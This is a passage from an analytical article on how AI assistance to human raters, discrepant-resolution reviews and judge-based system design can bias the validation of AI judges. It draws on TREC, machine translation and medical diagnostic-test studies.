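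The size of the losses is uncertain, partly because random assignment was not confirmed and some groups were very small. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided ratings for 640 questions about household robots, and only 13 supplied those for the test of bias and fairness, where both kinds of assistance appeared to raise accuracy by more than 30 points. A few unusually careful or careless people could have shifted those results.

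"Model wrong" also refers to the answer the model gave by itself, which could differ from the advice raters saw. On the factual questions, for example, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted raters. Sonnet's suggestions lowered committee accuracy on these questions by 26.3 points, probably in part because they were worse than the answers it gave alone.

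Errors in the reference answers could matter even more. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets only if at least 90% of the labels were correct. In the worst case, if 10% of the labels were wrong and Sonnet was right on all of those questions, nearly three in ten of Sonnet's apparent errors would be errors in the labels. They found at least one probable case. Raters seemed to have accepted a false accusation that an AI agent was acting suspiciously, but the transcript showed the agent leaking data, so the label was probably wrong. The true loss may therefore be smaller than 14 to 16 points, though a loss fits the direction of the results from Jain's more carefully separated groups.

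Such comparisons can easily go wrong, as two mistakes that Shi and colleagues caught in their own analysis show. On one dataset, old data had given the unaided committees about seven raters per question instead of three. Because larger committees are more accurate, the extra raters reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, the software silently discarded ratings that people had typed in an unexpected format. It dropped 25.8% of unaided ratings but only 0.08% of those made with Gemini's subtasks, and this difference accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent benefit on that dataset.

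### When a more accurate label is a worse test

In every comparison below, the gap between raters' accuracy on the assistant's right and wrong answers widened when they had help. (Some figures are calculated from the published totals.)

| Form of help | Assistant right: alone → helped | Assistant wrong: alone → helped | Gap in points: alone → helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain: evidence | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% | 10 → 15 |
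| Jain: evidence, reasoning, verdict | 71.3% → 86% | 61.5% → about 45% | 10 → 41 |
| Xu: two suggestions | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% | 24 → 36 |
| Shi: Sonnet's candidates | 76.3% → 83.6% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 40 → 63 |
| Shi: Gemini's subtasks | 77.6% → 89.1% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 41 → 67 |

The effect on validation is easiest to see if the fact-checking assistant in Jain's experiment is also the judge being tested. Its true accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences was 60.5%. The next table shows how often it would have agreed with each group's individual labels, assuming that raters who were wrong chose the opposite label. A perfect judge would agree with the labels as often as they are correct.

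| Labels from raters who saw | Perfect judge's agreement | Assistant's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 58% |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 62% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 74% |

The labels in the last row are more accurate than the unaided ones, but they would make the assistant look better than a judge that never made a mistake. The evidence-only labels do better on both counts. They are the most accurate of the three, and they place the perfect judge 11 points ahead of the assistant, compared with 9 points for the unaided labels. (The true difference is 39.5 points, so none of these labels comes close to showing it in full.)

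A general condition follows from the agreement formula. Suppose a rival judge is right on a share *b* of items and the assistant on a smaller share *a*, and the rival's errors are independent of the labels'. More accurate labels reveal more of the rival's lead, while excess joint error between the assistant and the labels hides it. Assistance makes the labels a worse test if

rise in excess joint error > (*b* − *a*) × rise in label accuracy

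Since *b* − *a* is always less than 1, and usually far less, a small rise in excess joint error can outweigh a larger gain in accuracy. In Jain's experiment, the version with evidence, reasoning and verdict added about 7.5 points of excess joint error and only 2.5 points of accuracy, which makes the test worse however good the rival is. Gemini's help in Shi's study did the same, adding about 6 points of excess joint error and 2 of accuracy. Showing Jain's raters only the evidence added 1.3 points of excess joint error and 6 of accuracy, which improves the test if the rival is more than about 22 points better than the assistant. If the gap is smaller, unaided labels would show slightly more of the rival's lead, even though raters who saw only evidence were not over-reliant.

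If the judge is a different model that is as accurate as the assistant, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, excess joint error rises by about half as much. Showing raters evidence would then improve the test for any rival more than about 11 points better than the judge. Showing them the verdict and reasoning would still add about 3.7 points of excess joint error while raising accuracy by 2.5 points, so the test would still be worse than one using unaided labels.

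## Reviewing only the items on which judge and humans disagree

Because human labels contain mistakes, teams often have a person review the items on which the judge and the label differ. If the reviewer sides with the judge, the team corrects the label and recalculates the judge's score. Although the reviewer can side with either, this procedure favours the judge even if the reviewer never makes a mistake, because nobody reviews the items on which the judge and the label are both wrong.

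### What the review misses

With two possible labels and a perfect reviewer, there are four cases:

| Judge | First label | What the reviewer does | How the study scores the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Never sees the item | Correct |
| Right | Wrong | Corrects the label | Correct |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the label | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Never sees the item | Correct |

The judge gets credit for everything it got right, plus every error it shares with the label:

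score after review = true accuracy + share of items on which judge and label are both wrong

(With three or more labels, only items on which both give the same wrong label escape review.)

Suppose the judge and the labels are each 80% accurate. They are both wrong on 4% of items if their errors are independent, but the figure might be 12% if they tend to fail on the same items.

| | Both wrong on 4% | Both wrong on 12% |
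|---|---|---|
| Judge's true accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement before review | 68% | 84% |
| Score after review | 84% | 92% |

Review helps when the judge's errors are independent of the labels' errors, moving the judge's score from 12 points too low to 4 points too high. When the judge shares more of the labels' errors, review makes the score less accurate, moving it from 4 points too high to 12 points too high. The reviewed score is closer to the truth than the judge's original agreement with the labels only if the judge shares fewer than a third of the labels' errors.

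The score is also a poor measure of the reviewer's skill. The judge and the labels are equally accurate here, so each is right on half of the disputed items. A reviewer who tossed a coin would also side with the judge half the time and, on average, produce the same 84% and 92%.

Assistance makes this worse, because reviewers never see the errors that raters copy from the judge. In the earlier example, judge A helped raters make labels that were 84% accurate, and A and the labels were both wrong on 12% of items. Reviewing the disagreements would raise A's score from 88% to 92%, although A is right on only 80% of items.

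The corrected labels would be more accurate than before, at 88%, but they would share all their remaining errors with A. If the team then used them to test judge B, which is 90% accurate and makes errors independent of those in the labels, B would score about 80%. A would appear to be 12 points better than B, when it is actually 10 points worse.

### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They used it widely to evaluate DNA-amplification tests for infectious diseases because the traditional reference, bacterial culture, misses some infections. When a more sensitive test correctly detects one of these infections, the result can be counted as a false positive.

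Defenders of discrepant analysis argued that it usually gave a less biased estimate of a test's specificity than culture alone did, and that the remaining bias was small. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected both claims and used a typical published example to show that the method could overestimate sensitivity and specificity by enough to matter clinically. Hadgu also objected in principle to letting a new test help determine which patients have the disease. Lipman and Astles, in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias usually made the test look more accurate than it was.

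*Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* used a second method to resolve the results for samples on which its PCR test and the comparison test differed. This raised the PCR test's estimated specificity from 88.6% to 93.6%, its sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%, and the share of its positive results that counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of that improvement may have been real, but the samples on which both tests agreed could also have contained errors.

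The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises companies against the practice and gives an example of 220 patients whose true condition is known. A new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect reviewer examines the other nine and sides with the new test on eight, which raises its apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%.

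The new test was actually right on 212 patients. The difference between 212 and 219 is the seven patients on whom both tests were wrong. The original agreement was off by one patient, so the review made the estimate worse.

Sensitivity was distorted more. Of the 51 patients who had the condition, the new test missed seven, and the comparison test also missed six of those. The new test's true sensitivity was 86.3%, but the revised table implies 97.8%. The same could happen with an AI judge used to find rare unsupported sentences. If the first raters missed most of the unsupported sentences that the judge missed, reviewing only the disagreements would make its recall look nearly perfect.

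A review of disagreements can show which of the two is right more often. The FDA guidance accepts this if the reviewer uses a trustworthy standard, but warns that the review can't show how much more often. That warning is too strict for overall accuracy on the sample itself, because items on which the two agree count equally for or against both and don't affect the difference. In the example, only the new test was right for eight patients and only the comparison test was right for one, so the new test was more accurate by 7/220, or 3.2 percentage points. The warning does apply to sensitivity and specificity, and to patients outside the sample.

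Hadgu called the whole method unscientific, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a later systematic review, also notes that researchers typically advise against it. The arithmetic supports a narrower objection, to using the results to revise the score. Rechecking disputed items is still an efficient way to find mistakes, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports what further tests found on disputed samples but leaves the panel's performance figures unchanged.

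### The second look at TREC's disagreements

At TREC 2024, GPT-4o and the NIST assessors disagreed on 44% of the pairs that assessors judged from scratch and 28% of those whose labels they post-edited. Thakur and colleagues sampled 15 disagreements per topic, 537 pairs in all, and had another person judge them from scratch. They also ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same pairs with GPT-4o's prompt.

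| Kappa on disputed pairs | With GPT-4o | With the first assessor |
|---|---|---|
| New assessor, from-scratch topics | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| New assessor, post-edited topics | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama, from-scratch topics | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama, post-edited topics | 0.46 | −0.06 |

On the from-scratch topics, the new assessor chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time and the first assessor's 31%. On the post-edited topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. The new assessor chose the third option in the remaining cases.

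These kappas are not comparable with kappas for a whole dataset, because the sample leaves out every pair on which GPT-4o and the first assessor agreed. Many of those were probably easy pairs that the new assessor would have labelled the same way. Suppose three people label 100 sentences as supported or not, and all agree on 90. On the other ten, the first two disagree, and the third sides with each of them five times. The third person then agrees with each of the others on 95% of the 100 sentences but on only 50% of the disputed ones, where kappa would be about zero.

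The two columns also depend on each other. On a disputed pair, the new assessor could match GPT-4o or the first assessor but never both, so each match with GPT-4o rules out a match with the first assessor. A kappa of −0.03 therefore doesn't mean that the first assessors labelled at random.

The columns are still worth comparing. If the new assessor was right, GPT-4o was more accurate than the first assessors by about 9 points on the from-scratch topics (a 20-point lead on the 44% of pairs where they disagreed) and by about 4 points on the post-edited ones. These figures are rough, partly because the sample weighted every topic equally, regardless of how many disagreements it had.

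But the new assessor was one person and may have had a different standard. That person chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, while the first assessors chose "no support" for 47% of them. GPT-4o generally gave higher support ratings than the first assessors, so a lenient reviewer would agree with it more often, even where the first assessor had read the passage correctly and applied a stricter standard.

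Some disagreements clearly came from mistakes by the human assessors or GPT-4o. One assessor marked a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported by a passage that didn't support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes assigned "partial support" when a passage shared only the sentence's theme, and once failed to distinguish police from security specialists.

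On the post-edited topics, every disagreement arose because an assessor saw GPT-4o's label and changed it. The new assessor preferred GPT-4o's label more often than the one that replaced it, so by that person's standard the changes made labels worse more often than better. The sample excludes cases in which an assessor kept a wrong label, and those cases are needed to detect anchoring. The review also covered none of the roughly 6,800 pairs, across both conditions, on which GPT-4o and the first assessors agreed. It therefore can't show how accurate either was, though it gives some reason to think that GPT-4o was more accurate than the first assessors.

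Llama agreed with GPT-4o even more than the new assessor did. If both models overuse "partial support", a label each gave to about half of the disputed pairs, a review by Llama would have confirmed many of GPT-4o's mistakes.

### SAFE and the fact-checkers it disagreed with

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early case. It describes SAFE, a fact-checking system that uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, search Google for each one and decide whether the results support it. The researchers compared SAFE's verdicts with existing crowdsourced labels for about 16,000 facts, and the two matched on 72%. They then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves and found that SAFE was right on 76 and the crowd workers on 19.

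If the sample is representative, SAFE was about 16 points more accurate than the crowd workers (a 57-point lead on 28% of the facts), which supports the researchers' conclusion that SAFE outperformed the workers. This result doesn't show how accurate SAFE was, because the researchers didn't recheck the facts on which SAFE and the workers agreed. Correcting the disputed labels would have raised SAFE's score from 72% to about 93%, but that is only an upper limit on its accuracy, because some of the agreed labels could be wrong.

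The comparison also favoured SAFE because the crowd workers had checked facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disputes could both search the wider web. Some of the workers' "errors" may have been correct judgements that Wikipedia didn't support a fact.

### Keeping the second look out of the score

Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) conducted their second review more carefully in *DyMT-ESB*. Their benchmark measures whether chatbots express or reinforce social stereotypes over several turns of conversation, and GPT-4o-mini judges each response as biased or not. To validate the judge, three of the paper's authors independently labelled 125 responses from 25 conversations. They then reviewed the responses on which their own label differed from the judge's, this time with the judge's label and reasons in view, and decided whether the judge's label was acceptable.

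| | Independent labels | After the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with human majority | 79% | 97% |
| Kappa, judge and human majority | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Humans agree with each other | 74% | 83% |
| Fleiss' kappa (for several raters), humans only | 0.35 | 0.68 |

The second column alone makes the judge look almost perfect, but the procedure could hardly have lowered its score, because the annotators didn't review the responses on which they already agreed with it. Settling each disagreement between the majority and the judge by coin toss would have raised agreement from 79% to about 90%. The annotators' revisions raised it further, perhaps because the judge's reasons were good, or perhaps because the reasons swayed them.

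The test had also become easier for the judge to pass, because a person may find a label acceptable without thinking it is the best one, especially when deciding whether a response subtly reinforces a stereotype. Agreement among the humans rose for a similar reason, since all three were now considering the same labels and reasons from the judge.

Hida and colleagues used the independent labels for their main validation. They put the annotators' second look at the disagreements in an appendix and said that readers shouldn't treat it as an independent measure of agreement. Used this way, the second look is helpful because it suggests that many of the disagreements involved borderline responses, and the annotators' concessions aren't counted as evidence of the judge's accuracy.

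### Using models to repair benchmarks

Researchers also use models to find mistakes in the labels of existing benchmarks. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues used several language models to flag suspicious labels in four datasets that test whether a text is consistent with its source. Correcting the errors substantially raised the models' measured performance. Some of that rise must be genuine, because a correct answer shouldn't be marked wrong due to a bad label. But a search based on disagreement mostly finds the errors that lower models' scores, and tends to miss wrong labels that match the models' answers and so raise their scores.

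Using several models reduces the problem. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues ran a range of leading models on 15 benchmarks and inspected the questions that at least one model appeared to get wrong. With this method, a bad label escapes inspection only if every model gives the same wrong answer. That happens less often than with one model, but more often than one would expect from the number of models, as Kohli found with a panel of nine judges.

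The procedure that Huang and colleagues used for research reports can also miss mistakes in the experts' labels, since experts reconsider a label only when a model disagrees with it. But Huang and colleagues also planted claims with known answers, which can reveal these mistakes even when no model disagrees.

How much this matters depends on how the team uses the repaired labels. Fixing some errors in training data is usually better than fixing none. But when the team uses the labels to test a judge, the remaining errors are the most harmful ones if that judge, or a similar model, chose which labels to check.

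### Adding a random sample of agreed items

The remedy is to review some of the items on which the judge and the label agree. Under the FDA guidance, estimates are unbiased only if the team does this and the reviewer uses a trustworthy standard. The team can still check every disagreement, but it must choose at random which agreements to review.

In the earlier case, the judge and the labels are each 80% accurate, and both are wrong on 12% of items. Out of 1,000 items, they disagree on 160, and the reviewer finds that the judge is right on 80 of those. The reviewer also checks a random 200 of the 840 items on which they agree and finds about 29 on which both are wrong, which implies about 120 such errors among all 840. The judge was therefore right on about 720 agreed items and 80 disputed ones, for an accuracy of 80% with a margin of error of about 4 points. Reviewing only the disagreements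 would have given 92%.

The team has to weight the disputed and undisputed items by their shares of the full set. The judge was right on about 70% of the 360 reviewed items, but that figure understates its accuracy on the full set, because disputed items make up nearly half of the reviewed items and only 16% of all items.

Finding no errors in a sample of the agreed items is informative only if the sample is large enough. After 30 checks without an error, up to 10% of the agreed items could still be wrong (at 95% confidence). After 300 checks without an error, the limit is about 1%.

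The reviewer should see agreed and disputed items in mixed order, without the judge's verdict or the first label. Reviewers have more reason to look for a mistake when they know an item is disputed than when they know the judge and the first rater agreed. The reviewer also needs better evidence or expertise than the first rater had. Otherwise the reviewer may repeat errors that the judge and the first rater shared, and reviewing the random sample won't reveal them.

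## Whether AI-assisted labels still rank systems correctly

Many people use an AI judge to find out which of several systems is best, and they don't need an accurate score for every output to do that. A judge that passes too many sentences from every system may still rank the systems correctly, and so may labels with the same fault. A ranking can therefore be correct despite many label errors, as long as the errors don't favour particular systems.

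### Kendall's tau

Researchers usually compare two rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which is calculated from every pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same system ahead, and discordant if they don't.

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Suppose human labels rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, E. The two rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs and disagree only on B and C, so Kendall's τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The share of pairs ordered differently is (1 − τ)/2.

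When many systems are compared, favouritism towards one of them barely lowers τ. If the judge moved E from last place to first, four of the ten pairs would be discordant and τ would be 0.2. The same move among 45 systems would make only 44 of 990 pairs discordant, and τ would still be 0.91.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose that sources support 80% of system X's sentences and 70% of system Y's, and that raters mislabel 20% of sentences of either kind. X's measured score is then 68%, and Y's is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. As with judges A and B and the unaided labels, the gap shrinks but the order holds. In general, if the error rates are the same for every system:

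measured gap = true gap × (1 − error rate on supported sentences − error rate on unsupported sentences)

The order is safe, apart from chance, unless the two error rates add up to 1 or more.

Now suppose Y is built on the same model as the assistant. The assistant misses many of Y's mistakes, and raters who follow it pass half of Y's unsupported sentences instead of a fifth. Y's score rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%, which puts it ahead of X. Collecting more labels of this kind would only make the wrong order look more certain.

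*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes two precedents from TREC's search tasks, where assessors decide which documents are relevant to a topic. Ellen Voorhees found in 1998 that assessors disagreed about relevance but that their disagreements didn't affect the order of the systems. Soboroff and two colleagues then tried an extreme version, marking randomly chosen documents as relevant, and the best systems appeared to be the worst. Other researchers later explained that the errors, though random across documents, were biased against the best systems. The random choice tended to pick documents that many systems had found, so it penalised the best systems for finding documents that the others had missed.

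### High correlations at TREC 2024

The support study at TREC 2024 gives some of the best evidence that two sets of labels can rank systems similarly even when they differ on many individual items. Thakur and colleagues gave each citation 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, then averaged the points for each of 45 systems. The rankings from GPT-4o's labels and from the human assessors' labels had a τ above 0.79, both on the topics that assessors judged from scratch and on those where they saw GPT-4o's label. A τ that high means the two rankings order at most about one pair of systems in ten differently, even though GPT-4o and the assessors gave different labels to 44% of the items judged from scratch.

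The published counts imply that GPT-4o gave citations an average of 0.64 points on the from-scratch topics, while the assessors gave 0.53. That difference would matter to anyone who needed the scores themselves, but it had little effect on how the systems ranked. Several of the systems appear from their names to have used GPT-4o, and the judge may have favoured them. A single τ for all 45 systems isn't enough to rule that out.

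*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) examined 77 runs from the same track. A run is one set of search results that a team submits. The study's AI judge was UMBRELA, an open-source tool that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is. The study compared UMBRELA's ranking of the runs with rankings from three kinds of human label.

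| How assessors worked | τ with UMBRELA's ranking |
|---|---|
| Without help | 0.890 |
| Without help, after UMBRELA had filtered the passages | 0.885 |
| With UMBRELA's grade in view | 0.867 |

Showing assessors UMBRELA's grades did not bring their overall ranking of runs any closer to UMBRELA's. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual assessment for ranking runs, and that having people work alongside it brought no obvious benefit.

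The result was different when they ranked the runs on each topic separately. The average τ was 0.553 with unaided labels and 0.718 when assessors could see UMBRELA's grade. A likely explanation is that a ranking on one topic depends on few labels, so each label that assessors adopt from UMBRELA has a large effect. Averaging over many topics already removes much of the random disagreement, so assistance can raise τ less. But the two conditions used different topics, as in the support study, and this may explain some of the rise.

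Each τ compares UMBRELA with human labels for one set of topics. Nobody labelled the same topics both with and without help, so we can't tell whether assisted labels would have ranked the runs in the same order as unaided ones. If UMBRELA and the assessors it assisted were biased towards the same runs, that shared bias would raise τ without making either ranking more accurate.

Assessors also had no chance to correct some of UMBRELA's mistakes. According to the data page for NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track*, the assisted conditions left out every passage that UMBRELA had graded below 1. TREC normally treats unjudged passages as irrelevant. If it did so here, a system that found a relevant passage UMBRELA had rejected would have received no credit for it.

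### Disagreement among the best systems

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reject the conclusion that UMBRELA can replace human assessors. They first object that weak systems inflate τ, because any reasonable judge can tell them from strong ones. When they dropped the 15 lowest-ranked of 75 systems, τ fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Among the 20 best systems it was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on the order of about a quarter of the pairs. UMBRELA's top system ranked fifth with human labels, and the assessors' top system ranked sixth with UMBRELA. Disagreement among the best systems matters because researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats them.

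A low τ among the top systems doesn't prove that UMBRELA was biased. Any two rankings will disagree more about systems of similar quality, and the human ranking came from only 27 topics. Clarke and Dietz accept that noise may explain some of the differences. A second team of human assessors might also have ordered the top 20 differently, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the disagreement UMBRELA caused. Still, the figures show that an overall τ of 0.89 gives little assurance about which system is best.

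(The high correlation wasn't new either. Faggioli and colleagues had found a τ of 0.86 using GPT-3.5, in work they discuss in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023). They nevertheless argued against abandoning human assessment, partly because of circularity.)

### Systems built around the judge

A search system can use a judge to grade its own results and move the highest-graded passages to the top. If the same judge then evaluates the system, the evaluation relies on essentially the same grades that the system used to rank its results.

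Clarke's team entered a system at TREC 2024 to demonstrate this. The system pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the best ones in pairs. It ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the human assessors' labels. That difference alone would lower τ between the two rankings by less than 0.02.

Using a judge inside a system can also really improve the system. Another of the team's entries re-ranked the organisers' baseline results with a relevance prompt. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA and from 9th to 4th under human labels. Developers therefore have a good reason to use judges this way, even if they don't want to game the evaluation.

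Clarke and Dietz used UMBRELA's grades to re-rank every submitted system's results, to see what would happen if everyone did this. They then compared UMBRELA's ranking of the systems with the human ranking again.

| Systems compared | τ as submitted | τ after re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

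The scores changed even more than the order. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels on NDCG, a measure of search quality with a maximum of 1. The same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

The simulation is a worst case, because the systems used exactly the grades that later determined their scores. A developer who used a similar judge would probably gain less. The negative τ for the top five is weak evidence, since it rests on ten pairs, and a random order would produce a τ at least that low about a quarter of the time. Among the top 20, most of the disagreement existed before any re-ranking. Re-ranking also made the systems more alike, which would lower τ even with an unbiased judge. But none of this explains why systems with near-perfect UMBRELA scores had human scores of about 0.7.

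UMBRELA also produced those labels without human review, which is equivalent to raters accepting every suggestion. Assisted labels should distort a ranking less, and how much less depends on how often raters accept the assistant's wrong suggestions.

Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that the problem will grow as judges spread. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems, most of which don't contain it. Good results encourage developers to build the judge into their next systems, and it must then rank systems unlike the ones it was validated on. Using several judges or keeping the prompts secret offers limited protection, because developers can adopt similar methods.

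Labels can also be poor even when they rank past systems correctly. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of chatbot evaluation in which the automatic and human rankings of systems matched perfectly, but agreement on individual responses was as low as 0.12 on some measures. Errors that cancel out for one group of systems may not do so for the next.

Dietz therefore recommends checking judges against fresh human labels for current systems in every evaluation cycle, and sees TREC's Auto-Judge project as a way to support this. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* makes a similar point about judges that check each answer against a list of required facts. The list is an effective safeguard if people decide what goes on it, but not if a model generates it.

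### The ceiling on what labels can measure

Soboroff objects more generally that whoever writes the answer key sets a ceiling, because no system can score higher than one that reproduces the key exactly. In search, reproducing the key means ranking every document marked relevant ahead of all the others. A better system would depart from the key, for example by finding a relevant document that the key omits, and the evaluation would count that as a mistake. If today's model writes the key, a better model next year could score lower than today's.

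Human labels also impose a ceiling on measured performance, as Soboroff acknowledges, because assessors make mistakes and a system that avoided them would lose points. But search systems are supposed to serve people, so human judgement is a sensible target. Human assessors also aren't a component of the systems being compared, while the model that produces the labels may well be.

The ceiling on scores doesn't always put systems in the wrong order. Suppose each item has two possible labels and a model writes an answer key that is right on 80% of items. System P is right on 85% and system Q on 95%, and their errors are independent of the key's. P matches the key on 71% of items and Q on 77%, so the key ranks them correctly even though both are more accurate than it is. But a third system that uses the model that wrote the key would rank first with a score of 100%, despite being right on only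 80% of items. The ceiling therefore distorts rankings most when some systems are related to the model and others aren't.

Soboroff allows an exception for a model that knows more than the systems it evaluates, such as one trained on human relevance labels for the same topics. Raters who correct an assistant's labels can also raise the ceiling by adding knowledge the assistant lacked. But they can correct only the mistakes they notice, and TREC's assisted assessors never saw the passages that UMBRELA had rejected.

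### Pre-filled error marks in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have tested AI-assisted labels on a task whose main goal is to rank systems. Professional translators mark the errors in each translation, and the marks or an overall score determine a system's rank. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, first had GEMBA, a tool that prompts GPT-4, mark likely errors. Raters then corrected its marks and scored each translation from 0 to 100. They evaluated 13 sets of English-to-German translations, one of them by a human translator.

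| | Unaided | With GEMBA's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Raters marked a planted error | 56% | 71% |
| Raters scored the damaged version lower | 86% | 76% |

GEMBA alone marked 1.51 errors per segment, so the assisted raters' count was close to GEMBA's and far from the unaided raters'. The last two rows come from attention checks, in which the researchers garbled part of a translation and GEMBA left the damage unmarked. Assisted raters marked the damage more often than unaided raters did, so they were not simply approving GEMBA's annotations. But their scores, which determine the ranking, were less likely to reflect the damage.

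Zouhar and colleagues compared assisted and unaided scores with a separate, more detailed human evaluation and found that both ranked the systems about equally well. Assisted scores also produced a stable ranking with fewer segments. With ten segments, they ordered 84% of pairs of systems as they did with the full data, compared with 82% for unaided scores.

Stability is a poor guide to accuracy here, because GEMBA's marks reached 86% on the same measure without any human input. A tool that always favours the same system will produce a very stable ranking. Zouhar and colleagues justify their measure mathematically by treating each score as the system's true ability, minus the difficulty of the segment, plus an error. The difficulty cancels out because every system translates the same segments, but the errors average out over many segments only if they don't favour any system.

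Zouhar and colleagues had some reason to doubt that assumption, because both GEMBA and the assisted raters ranked a GPT-4 system first, and GEMBA runs on GPT-4. They regard the result as a sign of bias, although GPT-4 may really have been the best translator. They suggest using two different models to mark errors. They also urge people not to use these labels to evaluate automatic metrics (the equivalent of AI judges in translation), because the labels would favour the metric that had helped to make them.

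In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), 18 professional translators edited existing error marks without knowing who or what had made them. They left unchanged 81% to 83% of their own earlier marks, 62% to 67% of another person's and about 48% of an automatic tool's. To test whether the translators trusted existing marks too much, the researchers added false ones to one person's marks. They expected the translators to leave almost none of these unchanged, but the translators left 13% in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones, and one translator left 79%.

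Starting from a tool's marks nevertheless seemed to improve the labels. When used to decide which of two translations was better, they agreed more closely with a human-only reference, a set of marks that people had made and then reviewed. This is more convincing than a rise in agreement among assisted raters, because no tool had contributed to the reference.

But the raters who edited the tool's marks had already marked the same translations from scratch, so part of the gain may come from the second look. When raters reviewed their own marks, they added errors equal to 30% to 41% of their original count. Riley and colleagues did not test whether the tools' marks favoured systems built on the same models. To evaluate automatic metrics, they propose using marks that people both made and reviewed, rather than marks that began with a tool.

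*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) gives an early automatic ranking of systems in the 2025 machine translation competition, WMT25. It warns that this ranking might favour systems that use automatic quality estimates to choose among candidate translations. These systems are the counterpart of search systems that contain a judge. A ranking based on human evaluation was to replace the automatic one. WMT25 also ran a task for tools that predict error marks, using the marks from its human evaluation as the gold standard. If one of the competing tools had pre-filled those marks, it would have had the advantage that Zouhar and colleagues warn about.

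### When a ranking survives

Whether assisted labels rank two systems correctly depends on how far apart the systems are and how much more the labels favour one of them. In the example of X and Y, the labels gave Y 9 extra points because it was related to the assistant. They also shrank true gaps to 60% of their size, so X would have needed a true lead of more than 15 points to stay ahead. If Y had been unrelated to the assistant, any true lead would have been enough, given enough labels.

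AI-assisted labels should therefore be safe for separating strong systems from weak ones if none of the systems is closely related to the assistant or the judge. When unrelated systems are close in quality, the main risk is random error, so assistance that makes labels more accurate may improve the ranking. At TREC, however, 27 topics were probably too few to rank the top systems reliably, whoever did the labelling.

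A system related to the assistant or the judge needs more caution even when its lead looks large. It may use the same model as the assistant, have learned from that model's outputs, or use the judge to select its own answers. The Clarke team's entry was 23 places apart in the two rankings, which suggests how large the advantage can be. A high τ over all systems gives little assurance that a related system is ranked correctly, because one misplaced system hardly changes τ. Teams with a limited budget for unaided labels would do best to spend it on the systems near the top and on any related to the assistant or the judge.

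## Labelling designs that keep assistance apart from the judge

Teams can give raters AI help and still test their judges fairly if they limit the help to certain stages of labelling. A judge's mistake can reach a label when the rater sees the judge's verdict, relies on evidence or criteria the judge selected, or takes advice from a similar model. Each of the six designs below blocks some of these routes, and teams can combine the designs. None of them can stop a rater and a judge from independently making the same mistake.

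### Committing to a label first

In the simplest design, the rater records a label before seeing any model's output. The team may then show the rater the output and invite a revision, but it stores both labels. Only the revised label can contain anything copied from the judge.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge guilt differently when they see an AI's assessment before making their own judgement rather than after. In the study, 150 people in Spain read testimony from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a fictitious AI system's assessment of each case, and in the last case this assessment contradicted the testimony. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, then confirmed or changed that assessment. The other group confirmed or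 changed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgement.

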